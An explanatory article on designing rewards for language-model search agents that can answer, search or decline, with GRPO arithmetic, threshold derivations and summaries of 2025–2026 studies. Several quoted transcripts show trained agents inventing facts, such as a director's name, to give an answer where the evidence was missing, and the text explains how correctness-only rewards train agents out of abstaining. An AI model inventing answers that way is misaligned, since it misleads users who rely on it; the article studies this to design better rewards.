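# Reward design for language-model agents that can answer, search or decline

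## How search agents work and how they are trained

A search agent is a language model that can use a search engine while it works on a question. It writes search queries, reads the passages they return, and then either answers or abstains, for example by saying "I don't know". Some questions need no search because the model learned the relevant fact during its original training. Researchers call what a model can answer from its weights alone its parametric knowledge. Other questions depend on facts the model never learned or learned badly. Without search, the model often answers such questions fluently but falsely.

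Engineers first joined search to language models through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up passages, usually once, and the model answers using them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with agentic search, in which the model decides when to search, what to ask and what to do with the results. Early search agents followed hand-written prompts or learned to copy example transcripts. Many researchers now use reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts each question, a program gives every attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

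The reward therefore has to represent everything the designer wants. For a search agent, that means searching when a search would help, not searching otherwise, and declining instead of inventing an answer when the searches fail.

### One question from start to finish

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published transcripts from an agent they had trained. In one, the agent was asked in which city and state the singer behind Curious, a women's fragrance, was born. The agent wrote out what it needed to find, then sent the query "Curious fragrance information". The search engine returned an encyclopedia passage that named Britney Spears. A second query, "Britney Spears birthplace", returned a passage that mentioned McComb, Mississippi.

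At that point the agent had the whole answer. It searched a third time anyway, for the location of McComb, and then answered correctly. Jin and colleagues read the extra search as the agent verifying its own conclusion, which is a fair description, but the search could not have improved the outcome much: the city and the state were both in the previous passage. Searching when it cannot improve the outcome is called over-search. (A comparison model, trained in a similar way but without a search engine, decided that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.)

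*Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the loop behind the transcript. At each step the model has a history consisting of the question, its own earlier queries and every passage returned so far. It reasons in writing and then either searches or answers. If it searches, the program adds the new passages to the history and the loop repeats, until the model answers. The model declines by giving "I don't know" as its final output, so declining needs no third action. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first reasoning step to the final output.

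In another of Jin and colleagues' transcripts, the agent answered wrongly. The question asks who directed a film featuring both Steve Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in the television series *Bonanza*. The first search identified that actor as Ray Teal. The second, for a film with both men, returned a passage about Cochran's career that did not establish which film had both. The agent repeated the query and got the same passage. Its fourth query introduced the director Sam Peckinpah, whose name appears in none of the earlier passages that the transcript shows. The search returned a passage about Peckinpah, and the agent gave him as the answer, claiming that both actors had starred in his film *The Wild Bunch*. The correct answer was Louis King. "I don't know" would have been better for anyone relying on the agent, but the reward that Jin and colleagues used would have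 given it zero, the same score as the invented answer.

### The usual research setup

Search-R1 is the standard example of this kind of research. Other groups have kept most of its components, and *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still used it as the standard baseline a year later.

Jin and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, an open family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and added runs at 14 billion. The agents searched a frozen copy of Wikipedia from 2018 instead of the web. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) had split this copy into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. A dense retriever, a program that turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and looks for the closest matches, returned the top three passages for each query. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score over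 seven test sets was 0.375 with one passage per search, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. Jin and colleagues suspect that one passage too often misses the needed fact, while five bring in noise.

The prompt set no limit on searches, but the program limited the agent to four actions. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), whose reward scheme also targets abstention, used a similar setup, with five passages per query and at most three searches.

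Jin and colleagues used exact match as the reward, which is 1 if the final answer is the same string as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Programs that compute exact match usually ignore capitalization and punctuation. Exact match takes little compute and needs no second model as judge, but it can reject correct answers. When asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the agent answered "Weezer", which is the album's title, but received a reward of 0 because the reference answer was the album's nickname, "The Blue Album".

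A rollout includes the retrieved passages, which the model did not write, and Jin and colleagues left them out of the training update. When they included the passages, the average score fell from 0.431 to 0.343. One-shot retrieval without further training scored 0.304, and reinforcement learning without a search engine scored 0.276. The reward did not penalize searches, and the agent searched more often as training went on.

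The questions come from a small number of public sets. Most are "multi-hop", meaning that the answer takes facts from more than one place.

- *Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, holds real queries that people typed into Google, with answers that annotators found on Wikipedia pages.
- *HotpotQA*, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), has about 113,000 questions written to require several Wikipedia documents.
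- 2WikiMultiHopQA, which Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated from templates, has 192,606 questions, such as who Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather was.
- *MuSiQue*, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), chains single-step questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four steps. A second version adds questions that have no answer in the supplied text.
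- Bamboogle is a hand-made set of difficult two-step questions.

Experiments of this kind show how a reward changes the behavior of a small model under controlled conditions. They do not describe the newest commercial systems, which are far larger and search the live web. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limits in their own work. They used no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and because commercial search services cost too much, they used a local search engine, which lacks the noise and constant change of the web.

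### Accuracy, precision and abstention rate

Once an agent can decline, a single percentage no longer describes how well it does. Suppose an agent faces 100 questions, gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and declines 20. Liu and colleagues use three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered right: 50 out of 100, or 50%.
- Precision is the share of attempted answers that are right: 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.
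- The abstention rate is the share of questions declined: 20 out of 100, or 20%.

Suppose a second agent does the same on the first 80 questions but guesses on the other 20 and gets 3 of them right. Its accuracy rises to 53%, its precision falls to 53%, and its abstention rate is zero. A ranking by accuracy would put the second agent first, although it gave 17 more wrong answers and only 3 more right ones. Precision alone can also mislead, since an agent that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 has a precision of 100%. Researchers have combined the measures into composite scores, but these also have problems.

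### The three prices

A designer who wants to move these numbers can attach a price to three things.

A right answer earns a reward of 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −λ, where λ is the wrong-answer penalty.

Each search lowers the reward by a penalty, c. A designer can also penalize only some searches, as *SAAS* (2026) does with those its method classifies as unnecessary or redundant.

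**Abstentions.** The abstention reward is what the agent gets for declining when a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

Search-R1 sets all three to zero. It uses a correctness-only reward, which gives credit only for right answers and scores wrong answers and abstentions the same. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained this way almost stop declining to answer.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

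A reward is a number attached to a rollout, and the training method determines what the model learns from it. Search agents are very often trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward, then compares each rollout's reward with the prediction. GRPO removes the second network and instead compares the rewards of several rollouts sampled on the same question.

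Jin and colleagues tried both PPO and GRPO. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed in long runs, and they made PPO their default. PPO scored 0.431 to GRPO's 0.350 on the 7-billion-parameter base model, but GRPO scored slightly higher on both 3-billion-parameter versions.

The quantity that GRPO computes for each rollout is the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

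Take an invented group of five rollouts on the fragrance question, under a correctness-only reward.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two searches, then "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
| No search, then "Houston, Texas" | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| One search, then "New Orleans, Louisiana" | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Four searches and no answer | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
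| Two poor searches, then "I don't know" | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The mean is 0.2. The squared distances from it add up to 0.8 and average 0.16, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.16, or 0.4. Dividing each reward's distance from the mean by 0.4 gives the last column. Training then makes the text of the first rollout more likely and the text of the other four less likely, in proportion to the advantages. The honest abstention has the same negative advantage as the two answers that name the wrong city, so training discourages it just as strongly.

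This basic form of GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in a rollout. If the successful rollout had included a needless third search, as the real one did, training would have reinforced that search along with the useful ones.

The size of each rollout's advantage also depends on how many rollouts in the group are right. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of a right rollout as the square root of the ratio of wrong to right rollouts. If one rollout in five is right, its advantage is √4, or 2. If four are right, each of them gets 0.5 and the wrong one gets −2.

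When all five rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula becomes zero divided by zero, and standard programs set the advantage to 0, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The same happens when all five are right, so in both cases the model learns nothing about the question from the group. *DAPO* (2025) and, for search agents, *DSPO* (2025) discard such groups and train only on those with both right and wrong rollouts.

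This is common in hard search tasks. In the *FALCA* (2026) training runs on long searches, about 66% of groups had identical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) offers the same mechanism as a reason exact match did worse than a reward with partial credit, although the researchers had not logged the figures needed to test this directly.

Changing the rewards changes which groups provide a training signal. Suppose four rollouts are wrong, the fifth declines, and the abstention reward is 0.5. The mean reward is now 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the abstention gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. This group would provide no signal under the correctness-only reward, but it now pushes the model toward declining as strongly as the group in the table pushed it toward the right answer.

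An abstention reward of 0.05 would have given the same +2 and −0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The same is true of search costs. If all five rollouts are right, four with two searches and one with three, a cost of 0.05 per search gives rewards of 0.90 and 0.85 and advantages of +0.5 and −2, and a cost of 0.001 gives the same advantages. The size of the gap between rewards doesn't change the advantages when a group contains only two different rewards, but it does when there are three or more, for instance for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

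*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the advantages in the search-cost example would be +0.01 and −0.04 at a cost of 0.05, and one-fiftieth as large at a cost of 0.001. The same reward formula can therefore train a model quite differently depending on whether the division is included.

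## When answering, searching or declining has the highest expected reward

A designer can check the rewards and penalties before training anything by imagining an ideal agent that has accurate estimates of its chances of success and always chooses the option with the highest expected reward. Expected reward is the average the agent would receive if it met the same situation many times. If the rewards and penalties would lead even this agent to guess or to search pointlessly, a better training method won't fix the problem.

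### The answering threshold

Start with an agent that has finished searching and has a candidate answer, which is right with probability p. A right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. The expected reward for answering is therefore

p − (1 − p)λ = p(1 + λ) − λ

Declining is worth 0, so answering is the better choice when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. A penalty of 1 puts it at 0.5, a penalty of 4 at 0.8 and a penalty of 9 at 0.9. To go the other way, from a desired threshold t to the penalty that produces it, the formula is λ = t/(1 − t). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that answer questions from a collection of documents, used a penalty of 4 on the view that such an assistant should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposed that test makers state the threshold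 in the instructions, and suggested 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (It pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

A correctness-only reward doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the threshold for answering is zero. Any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected reward than declining.

If declining earns a reward a instead of 0, the expected reward of answering has to exceed a, and the confidence threshold rises to (a + λ)/(1 + λ). When λ = 0, the threshold is a. An abstention reward of 0.5 with no penalty therefore gives the same threshold as a penalty of 1 with no abstention reward.

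### What a search is worth

A search earns nothing by itself. Its value lies in the better decision that the agent may make afterwards. Before searching, the agent can have the better of two things, declining or answering now. Afterwards it has the same two options, but with a new probability p′ of being right, which depends on what the search returned. Averaging over the possible results gives

value of a search = average of max(0, p′(1 + λ) − λ) − max(0, p(1 + λ) − λ)

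The agent should search when this value is greater than the search penalty c. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) derives the same rule for agents that can look up stored evidence at a penalty. It also shows that the value is never negative for an ideal agent, which can ignore what it finds and act as it would have without searching. A real agent can be misled by irrelevant passages, which Jin and colleagues suspected was why five passages per search gave worse scores than three.

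Suppose λ = 1 and c = 0.1. The answering threshold is then 0.5, and an answer that is right with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1. Three invented questions show how the rule works.

On question A, the agent's answer from memory is right with probability 0.95, and a search would raise that to 0.97. Searching would raise the expected reward from 0.90 to 0.94, but this gain of 0.04 is smaller than the 0.10 deducted for a search, so the agent should answer at once.

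On question B, an answer from memory is right with probability 0.2. Such a guess is worth −0.60, so without a search engine the agent should decline. The search corpus contains the evidence with probability 0.7, and if the evidence is there, each search finds it with probability 0.6. An answer based on the evidence is right with probability 0.9 and is worth 0.80. A first search succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so it is worth 0.42 × 0.80 = 0.336. In the other 58% of cases, the agent declines and gets 0.

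Searching is worthwhile on question B in large part because the agent can still decline if the search fails. If it instead answered from memory whenever the search found nothing, it would lose an average of 0.60 in those 58% of cases. Its expected reward would be 0.336 − 0.348 = −0.012 even before subtracting the penalty for searching, so it would do better to decline at the start.

Question C is like B, except that memory is right with probability 0.1 and the evidence exists with probability 0.1. A first search is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.048, which is less than the search penalty, so the agent should decline without searching.

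| Question | Best option without a search | Value of a first search | Best choice at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answer, worth 0.90 | 0.040 | Answer |
| B | Decline, worth 0 | 0.336 | Search |
| C | Decline, worth 0 | 0.048 | Decline |

The value of a first search is also the search penalty at which the agent breaks even. Any penalty between 0.048 and 0.336 leads to the same decisions on these three questions. Below 0.04 the agent would search on all three, and above 0.336 it would never search.

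### When to stop searching

A failed search on question B is a sign that the evidence may not be in the corpus at all. If the evidence exists with probability e, and a search finds existing evidence with probability f, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a failure as

e(1 − f)/(1 − ef)

For question B, the first failed search lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.28/0.58, or 0.483. The next search is then worth 0.483 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.232. Repeating the calculation gives the whole policy.

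| Failed searches so far | Probability that the evidence exists | Value of the next search | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.336 | Search |
| 1 | 0.483 | 0.232 | Search |
| 2 | 0.272 | 0.130 | Search |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.062 | Decline |

The agent declines after three failed searches. Each failure lowers the value of searching again, so once a search isn't worth its penalty, no later search will be. The agent therefore only has to look one search ahead.

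Over many questions like B, this agent would answer correctly 59% of the time, answer wrongly 6.6% of the time and decline the rest. In about 13% of the cases where it declines, the evidence was in the corpus and the agent gave up too early, so even the ideal policy makes mistakes. Its expected reward is 0.325 after costs. Stopping one search earlier or later would lower that only slightly, to 0.312. On this question, the reward differs clearly between searching and not searching, but it gives the agent very little incentive to stop at exactly the right moment.

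*A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968) studied a version of this problem in which an object is hidden in one of several boxes. Searching a box has a cost, finds the object with probability α if it is there, and earns a reward R if it succeeds. Ross proved that the searcher should never stop while some box has α × p × R greater than its cost, where p is the current probability that the object is in that box. Question B is the case with one searchable box, where α is 0.6, p starts at 0.7 and R is 0.80. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* adds a location that no search can reach, which corresponds to the 30% chance that the evidence isn't in the corpus.

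Ross also gave an example in which looking only one search ahead fails. An object worth 100 is in one of two boxes, and each search costs 50. The first box holds the object with probability 0.4, and a search there never misses it. The second holds it with probability 0.6, and a search there finds it 65% of the time if it is there. Any plan with only one or two searches loses money on average. A plan with up to three gains about 2 on average, because finding the first box empty makes it certain that the object is in the second.

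Search agents can face the same situation. On a multi-step question, an agent that rules out one candidate may learn where to look next, so a failed search can make the next one more valuable. The steady decline in the table for question B depends on there being only one thing to look for.

### Why the prices cannot be set separately

Changing one reward value can change decisions that seem unrelated to it. The next table gives the ideal policy for the same three questions under four sets of reward values, with c fixed at 0.1.

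| Prices | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | Answer | Up to three searches, then decline | Decline |
| λ = 0 | Answer | Up to three searches, then guess | Guess |
| λ = 5 | Search first | Up to two searches, then decline | Decline |
| λ = 1, abstention reward 0.5 | Answer | One search, then decline | Decline |

Without a penalty, the agent searches as before but guesses wherever it used to decline. On question B its accuracy rises from 59% to 66%, because one guess in five is right, and its precision falls from 90% to 66%.

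When the penalty rises to 5, the agent searches on question A even though it almost certainly knows the answer, because raising its chance of being correct from 0.95 to 0.97 now adds 0.12 to the expected reward. On question B, the agent gives up sooner, because even an answer based on evidence now has an expected reward of 0.40 instead of 0.80.

An abstention reward also makes the agent give up sooner. Declining already gives a reward of 0.50, so finding the evidence on question B now improves on it by only 0.30. After one failed search, a second is worth 0.087. Ross noted the reverse effect, that a penalty for stopping without finding the object works like a larger reward for finding it.

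The reward for declining and the penalties for wrong answers and searches are linked, as we can see by rescaling a scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer, and subtracts c for each search. Adding λ to every rollout's total reward and then dividing by 1 + λ preserves the ranking of rollouts. The equivalent scheme gives 1 for a right answer, λ/(1 + λ) for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, and subtracts c/(1 + λ) for each search.

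The same behavior maximizes expected reward under both schemes. With λ = 1 and c = 0.1, the second scheme has an abstention reward of 0.5 and a search penalty of 0.05. Standard GRPO would compute identical advantages under both schemes, whereas Dr. GRPO's advantages would be smaller by a factor of 1 + λ under the second.

The effect of a search cost c depends on its size relative to the gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer, which is 1 + λ when a wrong answer is penalized by λ. Raising λ from 1 to 9 widens the gap from 2 to 10, so an unchanged c becomes one-fifth as large relative to the gap. Replacing a penalty of 1 with an abstention reward of 0.5 narrows the gap from 2 to 1, so a search cost of 0.1 becomes twice as large relative to it. Two research groups that both report a search cost of 0.1 may therefore be discouraging search to very different degrees.

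### Subtracting a cost or multiplying by a discount

The design so far subtracts a penalty for searching from the reward. Another common design multiplies the reward for a right answer by a discount γ below 1 for each search. A right answer after t searches earns γ^t, while declining still earns 0 and a wrong answer still loses λ.

If each search subtracts c from the reward, then after t searches the rewards for answering and declining are both lower by tc. The difference between them is unchanged, so the threshold for answering is too. The agent should ignore the penalty from past searches and decide whether to answer based on how likely its answer is to be correct.

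A discount reduces only the reward for a right answer. Answering is now worth pγ^t − (1 − p)λ, and the threshold becomes

λ/(λ + γ^t)

With λ = 1 and γ = 0.8, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.50 before any search, 0.56 after one, 0.61 after two and 0.66 after three. An agent that is 60% sure of its answer should therefore give it after one search but withhold it after two. This difference has no obvious benefit for the user, because the answer is equally likely to be right in both cases.

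But a designer can use this effect deliberately. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer if the agent retrieved the passage that establishes it, and 0.25 if it did not. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1, so the threshold for answering is 0.09 with the passage and 0.29 without it. This gives the agent a reason to keep searching or decline when its sources are weak. *EchoSpec* also proves that a bonus based only on what the agent retrieved does not change the threshold, for the same reason that a deduction from the reward does not.

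A second peculiarity of discounts is that they reduce only the reward for a right answer, so searching does not lower the reward of a rollout that ends in a wrong answer or an abstention. With λ = 0, such a rollout earns zero whether it searched once or ten times. An ideal agent with no plausible guess would therefore keep searching until the program stopped it, however small its chance of finding the answer.

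A penalty for wrong answers doesn't solve this, because the agent can still decline without penalty after any number of searches. On question B with λ = 1 and γ = 0.8, the ideal agent makes up to nine searches before declining, compared with three under the subtracted cost of 0.1. It also makes up to nine on question C, where it declined immediately under the subtracted cost. It stops after nine only because the discount has by then made the expected reward of even an evidence-based answer lower than that of declining.

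By contrast, the discount is large on questions that the agent can already answer. Searching on question A lowers the reward for a right answer by a fifth and raises accuracy by only two percentage points. A discount can therefore discourage needless searches on easy questions effectively, but it is poor at stopping hopeless searches.

### Calibrate-Then-Act

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested whether a language model can follow such a rule when it has the necessary probabilities. In their question-answering task, a simplified version of the problem, the model can answer directly or retrieve a passage once, but it can't decline. A right answer earns 1 without retrieval and γ with it, and a wrong answer earns 0.

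The best policy compares two numbers. Let p_da be the probability that a direct answer is right and p_ret the probability that an answer after retrieval is right. The model should retrieve when

γ × p_ret ≥ p_da

For example, if retrieval gives an accuracy of 0.578 and γ is 0.5, the model should retrieve whenever its chance of answering correctly from memory is 0.289 or less.

Ding and colleagues estimated p_ret once, on a separate set of questions, and used the same value for every question. For p_da, they asked the model how confident it was. Its raw replies were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right) of 0.618. They then used questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into actual accuracy, which reduced the error to 0.029. They put the corrected estimate in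 the prompt, along with p_ret and γ, and let the model decide.

The test ran Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions from PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure facts. The discount varied by question, from 0.1 to 0.65, so retrieval always carried a large penalty.

| Method | Share of questions with retrieval | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
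| Model decides, without written reasoning | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| Model decides, with written reasoning | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| The same, with its estimated accuracy in the prompt | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

Accuracy more than doubled when the model always retrieved, but the reward was lower than when it never retrieved. Providing the estimates raised the reward only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293, but had a larger effect on when the model retrieved. Without the estimates, the discount had little effect on its decisions, and it tended to answer whenever it could produce a plausible candidate. With them, it retrieved much more often when retrieving reduced the reward a little than when it reduced it a lot, and its decisions matched the ideal rule most often.

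The effect was far larger in a puzzle where the probabilities are exact. Ding and colleagues adapted a problem solved by the economist Weitzman, in which a searcher pays to open boxes with unknown contents. In their version, one of three boxes holds a prize, and the model can either guess which one or first check a box, which reduces the prize's value. The model followed the ideal strategy in 23% of cases without each box's probability of holding the prize, and in 94% with it. An 8-billion-parameter model can evidently do the reasoning, but it lacks good probability estimates on factual questions.

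Ding and colleagues trained agents on a coding task with the same structure as the question-answering task, for which they reported no trained agent. In the coding task, the model could test its assumptions about a file's format before running code, but testing reduced its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning with discounted rewards produced an agent that always ran a test first, whatever the relative penalties. Training with estimated probabilities in the prompt produced an agent that adapted to the penalties, and the average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268. They argue that reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach a model how accurate it is, since a model trained for long on factual questions is more likely to memorize facts than to correct its confidence.

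### What the derivation assumes

The worked example assumes an ideal agent that knows four probabilities: that its memory is right, that the evidence exists, that a search will find it, and that an answer based on that evidence will be right. This is the strongest assumption in the derivation and the one most likely to fail, because a real agent has to estimate all four from the question and its search results.

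Bad estimates can be worse than none. In the coding task, the average reward fell to 0.203 when Ding and colleagues deliberately replaced the estimates with confident wrong ones. Vague estimates gave 0.251, slightly below the 0.259 from ordinary training without estimates.

Some of the probabilities are also harder to estimate than others. *AgentAbstain* (2026) separates tasks where the agent can see the reason to decline in the question or the list of available tools from tasks where the reason appears only after the agent sees the tools' results. Question C is the first kind if the agent can tell that the corpus is unlikely to cover it. Question B requires some searching before declining makes sense. An agent that declined every question it couldn't answer from memory would get C right and B wrong.

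The arithmetic for repeated failures assumes that searches are independent and have the same chance of success. This is often untrue of real agents. The agent that invented an answer about Sam Peckinpah had sent the same query twice and received the same passage, so the second search gave it no new information about whether the evidence existed. The example also assumes that the agent can tell a failed search from a successful one, and that a failed search does not change how reliable its memory is.

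The agent then has to act on what it knows. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using a search tool that they could deliberately break so that it returned paragraphs from unrelated questions. The agents had eight actions per question and, as in the task by Ding and colleagues, stopping meant answering. When asked, the models called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but they kept searching. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions.

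This led to fewer correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the program forced it to answer there, it was right on 114. For the smaller open models, answering at that point succeeded 15–17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time.

The agents also did not reliably act on their own probability estimates. Zhang and colleagues asked the models how likely they were to succeed by answering now and by continuing. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favored answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. Stating a penalty of 0.05 per search in the prompt, against a reward of 1 for a right answer, did little to make the smaller models stop when the evidence warranted it. They mostly waited until their last action to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question once it saw the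 penalty, but regardless of what its searches had returned. Stopping followed the evidence for every model only when the program forced the agent to answer after five useless results.

The answering threshold has the same problem. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put penalties between 0.1 and 100 in the prompt, which should move the threshold from 0.09 to 0.99. On a set of very hard questions, models such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash rarely declined, and did so about equally often at every penalty. GPT-5-mini scored −0.537 when its scores were scaled to the size of the penalty and averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Applying the threshold to the model's stated confidence would have raised its score to −0.087. Declining every question would have scored 0, so the stated confidence was too high for the rule to work well.

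Both experiments put the reward values in the prompt, and the models had not been trained on them. The results are evidence that a model won't work out the ideal policy from a description of the reward, which is a reason to try training it on the reward itself. However, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty builds a single attitude to risk into the model, so a user with more at stake can't ask for a higher threshold later. Yang and colleagues also prove that GRPO cancels λ altogether in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions.

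Finally, the derivation assigns a penalty to every search, whereas many systems have a fixed budget instead. The penalty for a search is then the value of whatever else the agent could have done with that part of the budget, and it rises as the budget runs out. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for this case that needs no training. At each step, it estimates how much searching, dividing the question into parts, or answering immediately would add per unit of budget, and picks the option with the highest estimate. The estimates combine a score for the progress of the search with hand-written rules. The controller beat four other methods on average, and most of the gain came from penalizing searches more heavily as the budget shrank.

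## What rewards for correct answers alone teach

An agent that maximized a correctness-only reward would guess instead of declining, and it would make every search that might help even slightly. Real agents trained with this reward seldom decline, even when the evidence is missing, and they often search when they could answer correctly without searching.

### Why abstention disappears

Under GRPO, a few lucky guesses are enough to train an agent to stop declining. In a hypothetical group of ten rollouts on one question, five decline and five answer, one of them correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +3 and each of the other nine rollouts −0.33. The advantages of the five answers sum to +1.67 and those of the five abstentions to −1.67. Training therefore makes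 the agent less likely to decline this question, even though four of its five guesses were wrong.

Rewarding only correct answers doesn't teach an agent to decline, because the agent learns nothing from questions it gets wrong every time. Those are the questions it most needs to learn to decline.

Some research groups replace exact match with F1, which measures how much an answer's text overlaps with the reference answer. This can encourage guessing even more, because a wrong answer that shares some text with the reference now scores higher than an abstention.

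Rewarding only correct answers can also teach an agent to search unnecessarily. On a multi-hop question, rollouts that search are right more often, so training favors searching. On a question that the agent already knows, rollouts are right with or without a search, so all the advantages are 0 and training does not discourage unnecessary searches. The habit of searching can then spread from hard questions to easy ones.

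### Abstention before and after training

Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, an agent that another group had trained from the same model. That group used GRPO on 19,938 MuSiQue questions and rewarded F1 and correct formatting. For the comparison, Liu and colleagues added an instruction telling both models to output "I DON'T KNOW" if they couldn't solve the question. The test had 80 questions, 20 from each of four multi-hop sets, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

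| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Abstention rate | Right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 41.25% | 50.76% | 18.75% | 33 / 32 / 15 |
| ReSearch, after training | 51.25% | 53.24% | 3.65% | 41 / 36 / 3 |

The counts in the last column follow from the percentages. Three out of 80 is 3.75%, so the printed 3.65% is probably a mistake. After training, the agent declined 12 fewer questions, got eight more right and got four more wrong.

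Whether this is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, training raises the total score from 1 to 5. With a penalty of 2, both models score −31, and with any higher penalty the untrained model does better. The trained agent is worse for a user who wants answers only when they are more than two-thirds likely to be right, and better for a user who is less strict. The sample is also small, so chance could easily explain a difference of eight right answers out of 80, though it is a less plausible explanation for the fall from 15 abstentions to three.

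In a larger test on 725 questions, the untrained model never declined without the instruction in the prompt. With it, precision on HotpotQA rose from 51.5% to 62.1%, while accuracy barely changed. A fair test of how training affects abstention therefore has to allow both the trained and untrained models to decline. Liu and colleagues also trained their own agents with a correctness-only reward, keeping the other settings the same as for their main method. At 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, each agent's accuracy equalled its precision, which means it answered every question.

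In one of their transcripts, for example, the trained 14-billion-parameter agent was asked where the director of the film *Winds of the Pampas* was born. It searched and correctly noted that the results did not mention the film. It searched again and got more passages about other films and about an Argentine director called Ralph Pappier. It then made up the claim that Pappier had directed *Winds of the Pampas*, looked up his birthplace and answered "Shanghai, China".

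Yang and colleagues tested the same failure more directly by removing the evidence. They took HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions for which they knew the passage that states the answer. To make a deleted-evidence question, they searched the corpus using the question, the answer and the passage, and hid the related passages that gave away the answer. They repeated this for up to four rounds and discarded any question whose answer still turned up. The agent's prompt allowed it to abstain.

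Before training, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of these questions. After at most 100 steps of training with the Search-R1 recipe, it declined 3–14%, depending on the run. Yang and colleagues also trained three base models with an exact-match reward on their own set of questions, again with a prompt that allowed abstention.

| Base model | Deleted-evidence questions declined before training | After exact-match training |
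|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 2.8% |

Llama rarely declined to begin with, so it had little abstention to lose. The two Qwen models lost nearly all of theirs.

The version of Search-R1 that Jin and colleagues released declined 0.2% of deleted-evidence questions with its original prompt and 36.6% with a prompt that allowed abstention. The second rate is still lower than its base model's, but far higher than that of the agents Yang and colleagues trained. A plausible explanation is that the original Search-R1 prompt didn't offer abstention as an option, so the model seldom abstained during training and the reward had few abstentions to discourage. Yang and colleagues did offer the option, but their reward scored abstentions no better than wrong answers. If this explanation is right, telling an agent that it may decline while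 rewarding only correct answers discourages declining more than never mentioning the option does.

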